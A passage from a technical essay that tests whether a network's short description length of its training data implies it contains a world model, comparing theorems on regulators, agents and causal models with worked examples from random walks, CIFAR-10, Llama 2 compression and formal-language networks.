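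A short description of the training data doesn't supply Wentworth's condition of minimal memory, because its length includes the program but not what the program stores in memory as it runs. A program that copies the whole history into memory can be shorter than one that summarises it, as the recounting shortcut shows. A different code could count memory too. Suppose Bob has to hand over to someone else after 1,000 tokens, and Alice's total includes the bits needed to transmit whatever Bob remembers. The walker's position takes 2.3 bits on average, while the history takes about 1,400. This code penalises storing excess information, but the memory still only has to be useful for the rest of the same walk. A requirement to answer other kinds of questions would have to come from somewhere else.

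In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (UAI 2026), Nayebi drops the requirements that choices be optimal and memory minimal. The agent must use its memory to make yes-or-no bets about what it would observe after a given series of actions. Its *regret* is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance. This differs from prequential regret, which is measured in bits. If two histories that call for opposite bets leave the agent with the same memory, it must do badly after at least one of them.

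The walker shows how much it loses. Take two histories that both end in "stay", one of which leaves the walker at position 1 and the other at position 5. The bet is that at least one R will appear among the next two tokens. From position 1 this has probability 3/4, and from position 5 it has probability 1/6. An agent whose memory merges the two has to bet the same way both times:

- If it bets yes, it succeeds with probability 1/6 instead of 5/6 at position 5, a regret of 4/5.
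- If it bets no, it succeeds with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4 at position 1, a regret of 2/3.

An agent whose memory does not separate the two positions has an average regret of at least 1/3 over the two histories, even if it bets at random. Any agent that does better on these bets must therefore have a memory that separates the positions. Nayebi's theorem generalises this calculation to agents that may make mistakes and remember more than they need.

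The conclusion depends heavily on which bets the agent faces. If every bet is on whether one named token comes next, the agent needs no memory. No token ever has a probability above 1/2, so the agent can always bet against the named token and do at least as well as by betting on it. Nayebi therefore requires a mix with enough bets where yes is clearly the better answer and enough where no is.

### Agents that cope with a changed world

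Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after the world changes. They represent the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. The payoff depends on both the decision and the environment, which the decision doesn't affect. Someone then intervenes by setting a variable to a fixed value or altering its value according to a rule, perhaps only with some probability, and tells the agent about the change.

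They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, an observer can reconstruct the part of the network that affects the payoff, including its arrows and probabilities, from the agent's decisions alone. This fails in rare cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the agent's shortfall and may miss weak causal links. The converse also holds, since an agent that has the causal model can work out good decisions after any of these interventions.

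The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. One of the paper's illustrations is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose 80% of patients have an infection, and the doctor, who has no test for it, gives an antibiotic only if a patient is more likely than not to be infected. If an earlier treatment has cured a random fraction q of the infections, the share of patients who are still infected is 0.8(1 − q), which falls to one half at q = 37.5%. An observer who sees the doctor stop prescribing at 37.5% can calculate that the original rate was 80%.

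The same method also reveals causes. If every patient's fever is brought down and the doctor still switches at 37.5%, fever doesn't cause the infection. If the switching point moves when the ward gets clean water, the water affects the infection.

A predictor can shorten its codelength by learning the right probabilities on the unchanged ward. But a model in which infection causes fever might encode the records just as briefly as one in which fever causes infection, because opposite causal graphs can fit the same records. Richens and Everitt make this point about a classifier with enough data to learn how labels and features occur together. To handle known changes to either one, the classifier must also identify the direction of causation, which generally requires interventions or additional assumptions.

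Their premise is demanding, because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal less of the network. The proofs also exclude tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, as they do in most board games.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in it.

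They call the table of transition probabilities the world model. This is a stronger requirement than a record of the current state, because it covers what each action would do. Let P be one of these probabilities and P̂ the estimate that an observer makes from the agent's choices. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals up to depth n, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

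The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent a choice. Suppose an action, such as stepping onto an icy stone, succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent must try it ten times and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first move shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent aims for more than 6 successes when r is 6, which has a 65% chance, but for at most 7 when r is 7, which has a 62% chance. From this switch, the observer can infer that the action's probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Requiring more attempts would narrow this range.

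For a perfect agent at depth 101, the formula gives a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.07, but one of 0.01 only to within 0.014. That second range includes zero, so even a very good agent need not know about rare transitions. And if all the agent's goals concern the result of its next action, the observer learns nothing definite. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the transition probability is.

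They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act partly at random and need only do well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act at random or see only part of the environment, and shows that less general agents also reveal a model.

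The theorem is surprising because it shows that an observer can recover probabilities from an agent that outputs only actions. A predictor already outputs probabilities, so if "contains a world model" meant only that someone could recover the right probabilities from the system's behaviour, a predictive match would be enough and the theorem would add nothing for predictors.

Codelength is a stricter test than simple bets. Nayebi proves that an agent's choices in even-odds bets may reveal only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probability itself, the observer must let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of success, and vary that chance. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error is at most about 0.07. Log loss tests the probability itself without any lotteries, because a predictor with the wrong probabilities needs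 extra bits even when it ranks the outcomes correctly. A short code therefore supplies this premise for the next token, but it can't supply the actions or the goals.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini defines the regulator's task in terms of compression. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps while the world produces a string of output. The gap Δ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on, and the regulator is good if Δ is positive. The regulator contains a model if knowing R shortens the shortest description of W, and the number of bits saved is the *mutual algorithmic information*, M(W:R).

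Someone who sees only the regulated output x can weight every pair of programs that might have produced it by the length of its description, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Ruffini proves that

$$P(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R) - \Delta},$$

where C is a constant and the observer also knows b. The paper concludes that a large gap makes pairs with little shared information exponentially unlikely.

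The pair's probability is roughly 2 to the power of a − K(W,R), where the joint complexity K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). Since the world produces the unregulated output by itself, K(W) is at least about b. The exponent is therefore at most about M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), and dropping the K(R) term gives the theorem.

But that last term matters because a regulator can't share more bits with the world than it has, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R). With the term restored, every pair has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much the two programs share. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer a regulator that contains a model. Pressing a radio's mute button during a very complex broadcast turns a complex output into silence, so Δ is huge, but the button contains no information about the broadcast.

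The claim does hold in a narrower form, when the worlds all have one given complexity and the regulators all have another. Each additional bit of information that a world and a regulator share then doubles the probability of the pair. Ruffini also states a bound on the combined probability of all pairs that share little information. That bound needs a further argument, because many individually unlikely pairs can have a high total probability.

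Although this theorem uses the vocabulary of description length, it concerns the output that a regulator influences, not its training data. A passive predictor does not influence its data. The walk is the same whether or not a network predicts it, so Δ is zero.

### A predictor that has seen only one line

The theorems ask for different things, and a short code meets only some of their demands.

| Result | What the system must do | What a short code can supply | What it can't supply |
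|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Keep an outcome steady without needless randomness | Simplicity | A task that requires information about the state |
| Wentworth | Choose optimally from a minimal note | A charge for excess information, if the code includes the memory | Varied later questions |
| Richens and Everitt | Decide well after known changes | Right probabilities before the change | Interventions |
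| Richens and colleagues | Reach goals with many steps | Right probabilities for recorded events | Actions and varied goals |
| Nayebi | Bet well, on average, from memory | Exact probabilities for the next token | Varied bets about the results of actions |
| Ruffini | Make the world's output simpler | A charge for the regulator's length | Influence over the output |

Suppose a network has learned the five-position walk perfectly, at 1.405 bits per token, and so meets the compression premise. Somebody then moves the right-hand wall from position 5 to position 4.

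An agent that is robust in Richens and Everitt's sense would use this news. The walker now spends 4/10 of its time at the ends and 6/10 in the interior, so coding with the correct probabilities takes an average of 1.351 bits per token. The trained network has no input for this news, so it still gives R a probability of 1/3 at position 4, where R is now impossible. It therefore uses 1.585 bits instead of 1 on a fifth of all steps, which raises its average to 1.468 bits per token.

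The original codelength did not indicate this. One network might store the wall's position in a single place, where a small change could update it, and another might spread it over thousands of weights. Both would have the same codelength on the original walk. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives no reason to expect the position to be stored in a single place, because nobody trained or tested either network on lines with different walls.

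The network may still have a model of the original line. Someone could append an L to a history, read off the new probabilities, and so work out what each move does. But the theorem adds nothing to what the predictive match already established.

Supporters of the compression argument can answer that the training data may contain the variety. Suppose every walk begins with a token that gives the length of the line, anywhere from 2 to 100 positions. A network that compresses these walks well has to use that token, and a wall at position 4 then just makes a line of a different length. Separate automata for all 99 lengths would take about 90,000 bits to describe, while one rule that treats the length as a number would take perhaps a few hundred. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument on a larger scale when they suggest that predicting text amounts to solving many tasks.

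This is a good answer, but the variety comes from the data, not the shortness of the code. Walks on a single line can be compressed just as close to their own limit. Spread over a billion tokens, 90,000 bits is less than 0.0001 bits per token, so we can't tell from a low loss whether the network has learned one rule or 99 separate ones. A better test would be to leave one length out of the training data and see whether the network can handle it.

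### Extracting a model and computing with one

A more general objection applies even when an agent meets all the premises. Most of these theorems treat the agent as a function from inputs to actions, and prove that an observer can work out a model from that function. They don't prove that the agent computes its actions from a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal would pass their test, just as Block's machine would pass a test of conversation.

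The theorems are still informative despite this objection. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's true probabilities from the agent's behaviour, so that behaviour must contain accurate information about the world. Since the behaviour is a function of the network's activations, the activations must contain that information too. By contrast, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe it as acting on a set of beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that even a purely random agent might be assigned beliefs in this way.

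The best reply appeals to description length. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. At depth 50, the either-or questions used to find each probability have 51 thresholds, which makes 102,000 questions in all. A table with one bit for each answer would take 102,000 bits. But a perfect agent switches its answer only once as the threshold rises, so a description of its answers needs only the 2,000 switching points, at about 5.7 bits each, or roughly 11,000 bits in total. The list of switching points is the transition table in rounded form.

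In this case the short description of the behaviour contains the model. The variety of tasks makes a table of answers long, and the preference for short descriptions then gives a reason not to use one. Neither condition is enough alone. However, the reply has the same weakness as the original argument from compression, because a collection of local rules could be much shorter than the table without being the shortest description. The reply also requires the code length to include the description of the agent itself, so a low training loss is not enough.

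A second reply relies on a bottleneck. Wentworth and Nayebi assume that everything the agent knows about the past passes through its memory. Suppose such an agent bets correctly at both ends of the walker's line. If somebody replaced its memory at position 1 with its memory at position 5, it would change its bet, because it has no other source of information about the past. Together, the theorem and the assumption show that the agent *uses* the distinction between the two positions, so it has the part of a model in use that concerns the state. They leave the dynamics open, because they don't show how the agent updates its memory or gets from the memory to the bet. Recurrent networks have this bottleneck, but transformers don't.

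For transformers, evidence that the network uses a world model has to come from experiments that edit its activations. Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circularity, since a system that adapts correctly to every such edit would already need a causal model. The warning is fair if someone assumes the adaptation in order to prove that a model exists, but it is much weaker when researchers observe the adaptation in an experiment, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

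Othello-GPT also suggests that the theorems' conditions, though sufficient for a model, are not necessary, at least for a model of the state. It was trained on one fixed distribution of random games, with no goals, interventions or later questions, yet it computes its moves from a representation of the board. Richens and Everitt themselves describe its behaviour as much like that of a causal model.

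## Which description length has been shortened?

According to Premise 1, the network gives a short code for its training data. Whether this is true of a given network can depend on whether Bob already has the weights, receives them in a two-part code, or rebuilds them from a prequential code.

Suppose somebody trains a network with 100,000 weights in a single pass over a walk of 10 million tokens. For the first 200,000 tokens, it predicts no better than if it treated the three possible tokens as equally likely. After that, it gives the right probabilities.

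| What Alice sends | Model (million bits) | Data (million bits) | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data, with no model | 0 | 15.85 | 15.85 |
| The data, when Bob already has the weights | 0 | 14.05 | 14.05 |
| The weights at 32 bits each, then the data | 3.2 | 14.05 | 17.25 |
| The weights at 16 bits each, then the data | 1.6 | 14.05 | 15.65 |
| The data in a prequential code | 0 | 14.09 | 14.09 |

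At 32 bits per weight, the network is a bad compressor, because Alice would use fewer bits sending the walk without a model. At 16 bits per weight, it is slightly useful if its predictions stay accurate after rounding. Under the prequential code, it compresses the walk nearly as well as perfect knowledge of the walls would. Its slow start adds 0.18 bits per token over 200,000 tokens, a prequential regret of about 36,000 bits.

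The prequential total depends more on the training run than on the final network. If training had made no progress for 5 million tokens and then reached the same final weights, the regret would have been about 900,000 bits. If Alice and Bob had started with a network that had already learned this line from earlier walks, the regret would have been close to zero.

### How deep networks came to count as compressors

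When Blier and Ollivier studied the question in 2018, it was far from obvious that deep networks compress data if the description length includes the weights. They compared several codes for the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, about 3.32, so the 50,000 training labels take about 166,000 bits.

| Code for the labels | Bits | Accuracy on test images |
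|---|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, with specially compressed weights | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Two-part, weights confined to a random subspace | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The three two-part rows use networks from other researchers' papers and count only the weights, so the true totals are higher. In the subspace method, Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to pick 2,900 directions in the space of possible weights. Alice trains only along those directions and sends 2,900 numbers instead of millions. She can then add about 1.5 bits per label before the message is as long as one with no model. The network misclassifies three in ten test images.

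Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced the idea behind the *variational code* in 1993. Alice doesn't commit to exact weights. She chooses a distribution β over weights, which amounts to a centre and a tolerance for each one, and sends a random draw from it. A wide tolerance makes a weight cheap, because most of its digits are arbitrary and Alice can use them to carry part of some other message. This refund is known as the *bits-back* argument. If α is a distribution over weights that she and Bob agreed on beforehand, the total is

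$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})}\right],$$

where x stands for the images and y for their labels. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from α to β, is the net cost of the weights.

Variational training minimises this total, so Blier and Ollivier expected it to do well. It produced a code twice as long as the prequential one, and the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and classified badly. Someone who knew only the variational results could conclude that the networks that predict best do not compress the data. Blier and Ollivier do not settle whether the cause is poor optimisation, too simple a family of distributions, or the length of the exact Bayesian code that the method approximates.

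The variational code separated learning from memorising, which a final training loss cannot do. Training a network this way on MNIST images of handwritten digits with their true labels shortened the code, and about half of the remaining bits described the weights. With random labels, the total code length settled at what it would be without a model, and the weights contained no information.

The prequential result has its own weakness, because the codelength depends on the training procedure and the amount of data as well as on the architecture. The best network tested, a deep convolutional design, predicted its first labels worse than chance. After about 1,000 labels it needed less than the no-model rate of 3.32 bits for each new one, but its running total took about 5,000 labels to fall below the no-model total. With only 3,000 photographs, the same network trained in the same way would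 have failed to compress the labels. Adding batch normalisation (rescaling of activations during training) and training on altered copies of the photographs also shortened the code.

### When the model is bigger than the data

The choice of code matters even more for language models. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They reported each result with and without the size of the model, which they counted as two bytes per weight.

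| Compressor | Size without the model | Size with the model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 200,000 weights | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1408.9% |

Llama 2 is the best compressor in one column and the worst in the other, where the message is 14 times as long as the text. Otherwise, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the networks, which processed the text in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while gzip and LZMA2 processed it continuously. Standard compression programs also couldn't shrink the weights much, removing only about a tenth on a transformer with 38 million weights.

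The 1408.9% figure is accurate for one gigabyte of Wikipedia, but the argument about world models concerns the training data, which is much larger. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the model saves 0.141 bytes per byte of text relative to LZMA2, so the weights and compressed text together become smaller than LZMA2's output after about 100 gigabytes of similar text. Meta trained the model on about two trillion tokens, or very roughly 8,000 gigabytes. If that text compresses as well as Wikipedia does, the encoded data would take about 700 gigabytes and the weights would add only 2%. So premise 1 probably holds for large language models even in a two-part code.

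But the same calculation shows that including the weights in the total description length constrains them very little. Fourteen gigabytes is 112 billion bits, enough to state more than three billion local rules at 30 bits each. The total can therefore be short relative to 8,000 gigabytes even if the weights contain all of those rules.

Delétang and colleagues note that a prequential code would give a different result, but they did not compute one because the training would have taken too much compute. When a model sees each token only once, though, its developers can closely approximate the prequential codelength by adding up the training losses over the run, because each batch is new to the network when it predicts it.

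### What the regret bounds

Blier and Ollivier interpreted the regret as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. This interpretation was informal because a prequential message has no separate part for the weights. In 2026, Yang and colleagues worked out which description of the weights has its length limited by the regret.

Yang and colleagues keep the images X fixed and imagine drawing new labels Y many times from their true probabilities, P(Y | X), and running the same training algorithm each time. Each possible set of final weights θ then occurs with some frequency T(θ | X). A code designed for those frequencies takes log₂ 1/T(θ | X) bits to describe θ, which is the description length in their theorem.

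The proof is short if training involves no chance. Let Q_θ be the probability that the final network gives to the labels, and Q_preq the probability that the succession of partly trained networks gave to them. The regret is then

$$R = \log_2 \frac{Q_\theta(Y\mid X)}{Q_{\text{preq}}(Y\mid X)}.$$

The theorem assumes that

$$Q_\theta(Y\mid X) \ge T(Y\mid X,\theta).$$

The right side is the probability that these labels were the ones used, for somebody who sees only the images and the final weights. By Bayes' rule, and because the labels fix the weights when training involves no chance, it equals P(Y | X)/T(θ | X). Substituting it for Q_θ gives

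$$R \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{T(\theta\mid X)} + \log_2 \frac{P(Y\mid X)}{Q_{\text{preq}}(Y\mid X)}.$$

The last term is, on average, the number of bits by which the prequential code is longer than a code that uses the true probabilities. No code can be shorter on average than that one, so the term's average is never negative, and dropping it gives the theorem that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights. If training does involve chance, the bits-back argument lets us subtract the bits that only record its random choices from the description length.

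The assumption is plausible when the network fits its labels almost perfectly, so that Q_θ is close to one, and when many sets of labels would have produced the same weights. It fails when the network fits badly, and it can fail when the weights identify the labels almost uniquely. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, because T has no formula.

It also fails for data like the walker's. A network that has learned the right probabilities gives the actual walk the same probability as the generator did. If anything about the random choices in that walk can be inferred from the weights, then T(Y | X, θ) is on average higher than that probability. Text also contains many unpredictable choices, and Yang and colleagues leave language models, where the near-perfect fit is doubtful, to future work.

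Even where the theorem applies, only somebody who already knew the generator could use its code, because T depends on the true label probabilities. Once the images are fixed, the labels determine the weights, so describing the weights in this code can't take more bits, on average, than describing the labels with their true probabilities. If the photographs leave almost no doubt about their classes, that number of bits is close to zero, however intricate the network. A short description in this sense shows that the generator and the training algorithm together make the weights predictable, but not that the weights have few parts or that any of those parts correspond to the generator's.

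Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test errors, from a theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford. They pool m training examples with n test examples and split the pool at random, and their code has to specify the split. This makes the guarantee empty. For a network without training errors, the formula permits b test errors as long as

$$\binom{n}{b}\Big/\binom{m+n}{b}$$

is at least a certain threshold. When b = n, meaning that every test answer is wrong, this ratio equals one divided by the number of possible splits. The threshold is that same number multiplied by a factor smaller than one, so the formula permits an error rate of 100% whatever the regret. The case for a link between regret and generalisation therefore rests on the experiments.

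### Bits that carry over to new data

The regret can also be large when a network has learned nothing useful. For example, if a network memorises 50,000 random labels with ten classes, the earlier labels don't help it predict the later ones, so the prequential code takes at least about 166,000 bits. The final network can encode all the labels in almost no bits, so the regret is also about 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier's best network, which had learned to recognise objects, had a regret of at most 45,300 bits.

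Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by comparing the prequential code with the final network's loss on new examples. If ℓ_test is the average of that loss in bits, the *excess description length* of n training examples is

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{prequential}} - n\,\ell_{\text{test}}.$$

For random labels, both terms are about 166,000 bits, so the difference is about zero. If the network becomes confident in its memorised answers, its loss on new examples rises above chance and the difference turns negative, which Donoway and colleagues take as a sign that training has damaged generalisation. For the walker, a network that has learned the true probabilities does equally well on old and new walks, so its excess description length equals its regret of 36,000 bits. The five-state automaton takes only about 130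 bits to describe, so nearly all of the 36,000 bits come from learning slowly and do not measure how much structure there was to learn.

Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a new task. The excess is small if the model already has the ability, because a few examples are then enough to identify the task, and much larger if the ability is missing. So a low value may mean that the network learned nothing, or that it had learned nearly everything before the count began. Finzi and colleagues similarly subtract the final network's codelength from the prequential one to estimate *epiplexity*, their measure of the structure that a limited learner can extract.

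The two quantities differ only in the loss they subtract, which gives the identity

$$\frac{R}{n} = \frac{\text{EDL}}{n} + (\ell_{\text{test}} - \ell_{\text{train}}).$$

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, the batch size, the random seed and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret per example had a correlation of 0.921 with the *generalisation gap* in loss, ℓ_test − ℓ_train, and 0.917 with the gap in accuracy. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these gaps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations across 99 networks were similarly high. Three of these networks, all of which fitted their training data very badly, had a negative regret, which can't bound any description length.

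A correlation of 0.92 is less surprising given the identity, because the gap in loss is one of the two terms in the regret. In networks that fit their labels almost perfectly, ℓ_train is close to zero. The regret is then the average loss on images that the network had not yet trained on, and the gap is the loss on test images that it never trained on. Yang and colleagues retrained at up to 40 points, so half of the labels were predicted by networks that had already trained on more than 40% of the data. The result shows that a network's performance on new images partway through training is a good guide to its performance at the end. This is useful because it requires no separate test set, but it reveals little about the weights.

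The test images also come from the same distribution as the training images, so a small gap does not show that the network would still predict well after a change such as the moved wall on the walker's line.

### Networks selected for short weights

Other experiments make the weights part of the objective. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for the networks with the shortest two-part code on *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. In one of these languages, each string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A predictor that has read aaab can work out the rest only if it has counted the letters.

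The length of a network in bits changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which copies networks, alters them at random and keeps the better ones. After training on 500 strings, the best network predicted the a-and-b language with the optimal loss on new strings, 0.258 bits per character. The best ordinary recurrent network had a loss of 0.510, although it was right 99.8% of the time where the next character was certain. The evolved networks were small enough that the researchers could read their counters and prove that the networks for several languages are correct for strings of any length.

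This is the best evidence that a network that gives a short code can also contain a model and use it. The counters hold the generator's state and change with each character, and the output depends on them. But the code has to include a description of the network, and there has to be enough data. With 100 examples of balanced brackets, the evolved network gave negligible probability to every illegal character at only 69.9% of steps, compared with 100% with 500.

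Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether ordinary training could find such a counter. They set the weights of an LSTM by hand so that it counts exactly, then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 different ways. The best trained network matched the exact network's loss to three digits (0.358), but on strings with up to 1,500 a's, it was right only 77.3% of the time when the next character was certain. It had learned to count, but its count became inexact on longer strings. It handled every string with up to 72 a's, although it had trained on none with more than 21, but from 73 onwards it began to accept strings with one b missing.

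The loss did not distinguish the exact counter from the leaky one, because strings long enough to expose the leak almost never occur in the data. But the exact counter's weights had a shorter description. With the weights written as fractions, its description-length score was about 3,920, compared with about 5,880 for the trained, leaky network.

Lan and colleagues then varied the weights of the exact network to see whether it was a minimum of each training objective. With the usual penalties, L1 and L2, which discourage large weights, some neighbouring networks scored better on the objective but were less accurate, so training that started from the exact network could have moved away from it. When the penalty was the number of bits in the weights, the exact network scored best among those they examined. They could examine only a small region, along two random directions, so a less accurate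 network with a better score may exist elsewhere.

Abudy and colleagues ran the corresponding training for six formal languages and found the same drift. On the a-and-b language, gradient descent without a penalty started from an exact network and shortened the encoded data by about 3 bits, from 1,532 to 1,529, while the encoding of the weights grew from about 270 bits to more than 5,500. The network saved the 3 bits by fitting accidents of the sample, which is how a network can encode its training data in fewer bits than the generator's own probabilities would need. Some of the extra 5,000 bits for the weights may be an artefact, since gradient descent produces long decimals that coarser rounding might shorten considerably.

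Counting the weights in the description length did not always favour the exact network, though. One of the languages, correctly nested round and square brackets, requires a *stack*, a memory of which brackets are still open and in what order.

| Network for nested brackets | Network (bits) | Data (bits) | Total (bits) | Excess loss on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network at the start | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | 0% |
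| After a search over weights only | 490 | 2,122 | 2,612 | 0% |
| After a search over weights and architecture | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2% |

The network with the shortest total description length is slightly wrong. Describing it takes 163 fewer bits than describing the best exact network, but encoding the data with it takes about 9 more. At that rate, Alice would need roughly 19 times as much data before the exact network gave her the shorter message. So when the sample is small, even the right kind of code can give a shorter total for an approximation than for the generator.

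### Equal lengths, different mechanisms

A network can reach a low final loss by memorising, but a two-part total well below the no-model length shows that it has found a regularity. To conclude that the network contains a counter or a stack, one must also show that it is close to the shortest possible network and that the generator's own parts are short to write in the chosen code. The evolved networks come close to meeting both conditions. We can't assume the same of networks trained by gradient descent on loss alone, because nothing in their training depends on the number of bits in their weights.

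A short prequential code shows that the training procedure picked up a regularity early enough to use it on later data, so we can rule out pure memorisation without inspecting the weights. But the codelength depends only on the probabilities that the network gave to each item in turn. If a network that updates the walker's position and one that recounts the tokens give the same probabilities throughout training, they have identical prequential codelengths and regrets. Donoway and colleagues say that models with similar values of their own measure may have very different internal representations.

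The two-part code takes account of the weights only by counting the bits they fill. The 100,000-weight network, at 16 bits per weight, and the table of the last token both give a total of 15.65 million bits for the walk, although the table takes only 70 bits to describe and cannot track the walker's position. Reporting the two parts separately would distinguish these two, because their data parts differ by 1.6 million bits, but it would not distinguish the network that updates the position from the one that recounts, because their data parts are the same and their weights could fill the same number of bits.

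## How many bits does a world model save?

Even when a code's length includes everything it should, the code can come very close to the shortest possible length without containing a full model of the generator. This can happen if the parts the network leaves out would save few bits.

### The cost of treating two states as one

Suppose two of the generator's states, a and b, occur on fractions π_a and π_b of all tokens and have next-token distributions P_a and P_b. A predictor that treats them as one state has to use a single distribution for both. Its best choice is M, the average of P_a and P_b weighted by how often each state occurs. Using M costs KL(P_a‖M) additional bits in state a and KL(P_b‖M) in state b, so the average cost per token is

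$$\pi_a\,\mathrm{KL}(P_a\|M)+\pi_b\,\mathrm{KL}(P_b\|M) = (\pi_a+\pi_b)\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_a,P_b).$$

JSD is the weighted *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the entropy of M minus the weighted average entropy of P_a and P_b. It is zero if P_a and P_b are the same, and it never exceeds one bit.

If a predictor can't distinguish the walker's positions 1 and 2, its best prediction at either one gives L a probability of 1/5 and the other two tokens 2/5 each. That distribution has an entropy of 1.522 bits, while the true distributions at the two positions have an average entropy of 1.351 bits. The difference is 0.171 bits, and the walker is at one of these positions 5/13 of the time, so confusing them adds an average of 0.066 bits per token.

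| Positions treated as one | Additional bits per token | Over 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.066 | 660,000 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.154 | 1.5 million |
| All five | 0.172 | 1.7 million |

The zero applies only to the next token. A recurrent network that merged positions 2, 3 and 4 in its memory would need more bits to encode later tokens, while a transformer could avoid this by recounting the tokens.

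Since the divergence is at most one bit, distinguishing two states that together occur once in a million tokens saves at most a millionth of a bit per token, however different they are.

### A rule worth a million bits

Suppose a rule applies once in every 100,000 tokens. When it applies, a predictor that has the rule gives the right token a probability near 1, while one without it gives that token a probability of 1/32 and needs about 5 more bits to encode it. This can happen when the second predictor doesn't distinguish a rare state from one that is 31 times as common. The rule saves an average of about 0.00005 bits per token, or about a million bits over 20 billion tokens.

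For Alice, that is a large saving. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, it saves that many after 200 uses, or 20 million tokens. An ideal two-part code would certainly include it. This is the best reply to the claim that rare regularities don't matter to compression.

But the rule hardly affects the loss. If the loss on individual tokens typically varies by about 2 bits around the average, an average over 1.6 billion tokens is uncertain by about 0.00005 bits. A network that is within 0.01 bits per token of the optimum could lack 200 such rules, each of which saves a million bits. Training may well find them, since a batch of 500,000 tokens would contain about five uses of each, but we can't tell from a low loss whether it did.

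Measuring only the tokens where the rule applies can tell the two predictors apart. They differ by 5 bits on each of those tokens, so a few dozen examples are enough, but someone has to know which tokens to look at.

### Legal turns without a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each of the seven columns, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but on a grid with 1,000 rows it chooses a legal move in more than 99% of states. If the players choose at random, its code for the moves is also the shortest possible until the first column fills up.

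If an automaton has no redundant states, the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, a standard result, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that sequence may be long. For one pair of boards, the shortest has four moves, while about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the two boards. A predictor that identifies the legal next tokens perfectly after every history also identifies all the legal longer sequences, but a predictor that is nearly perfect on next tokens may be far from perfect on longer sequences.

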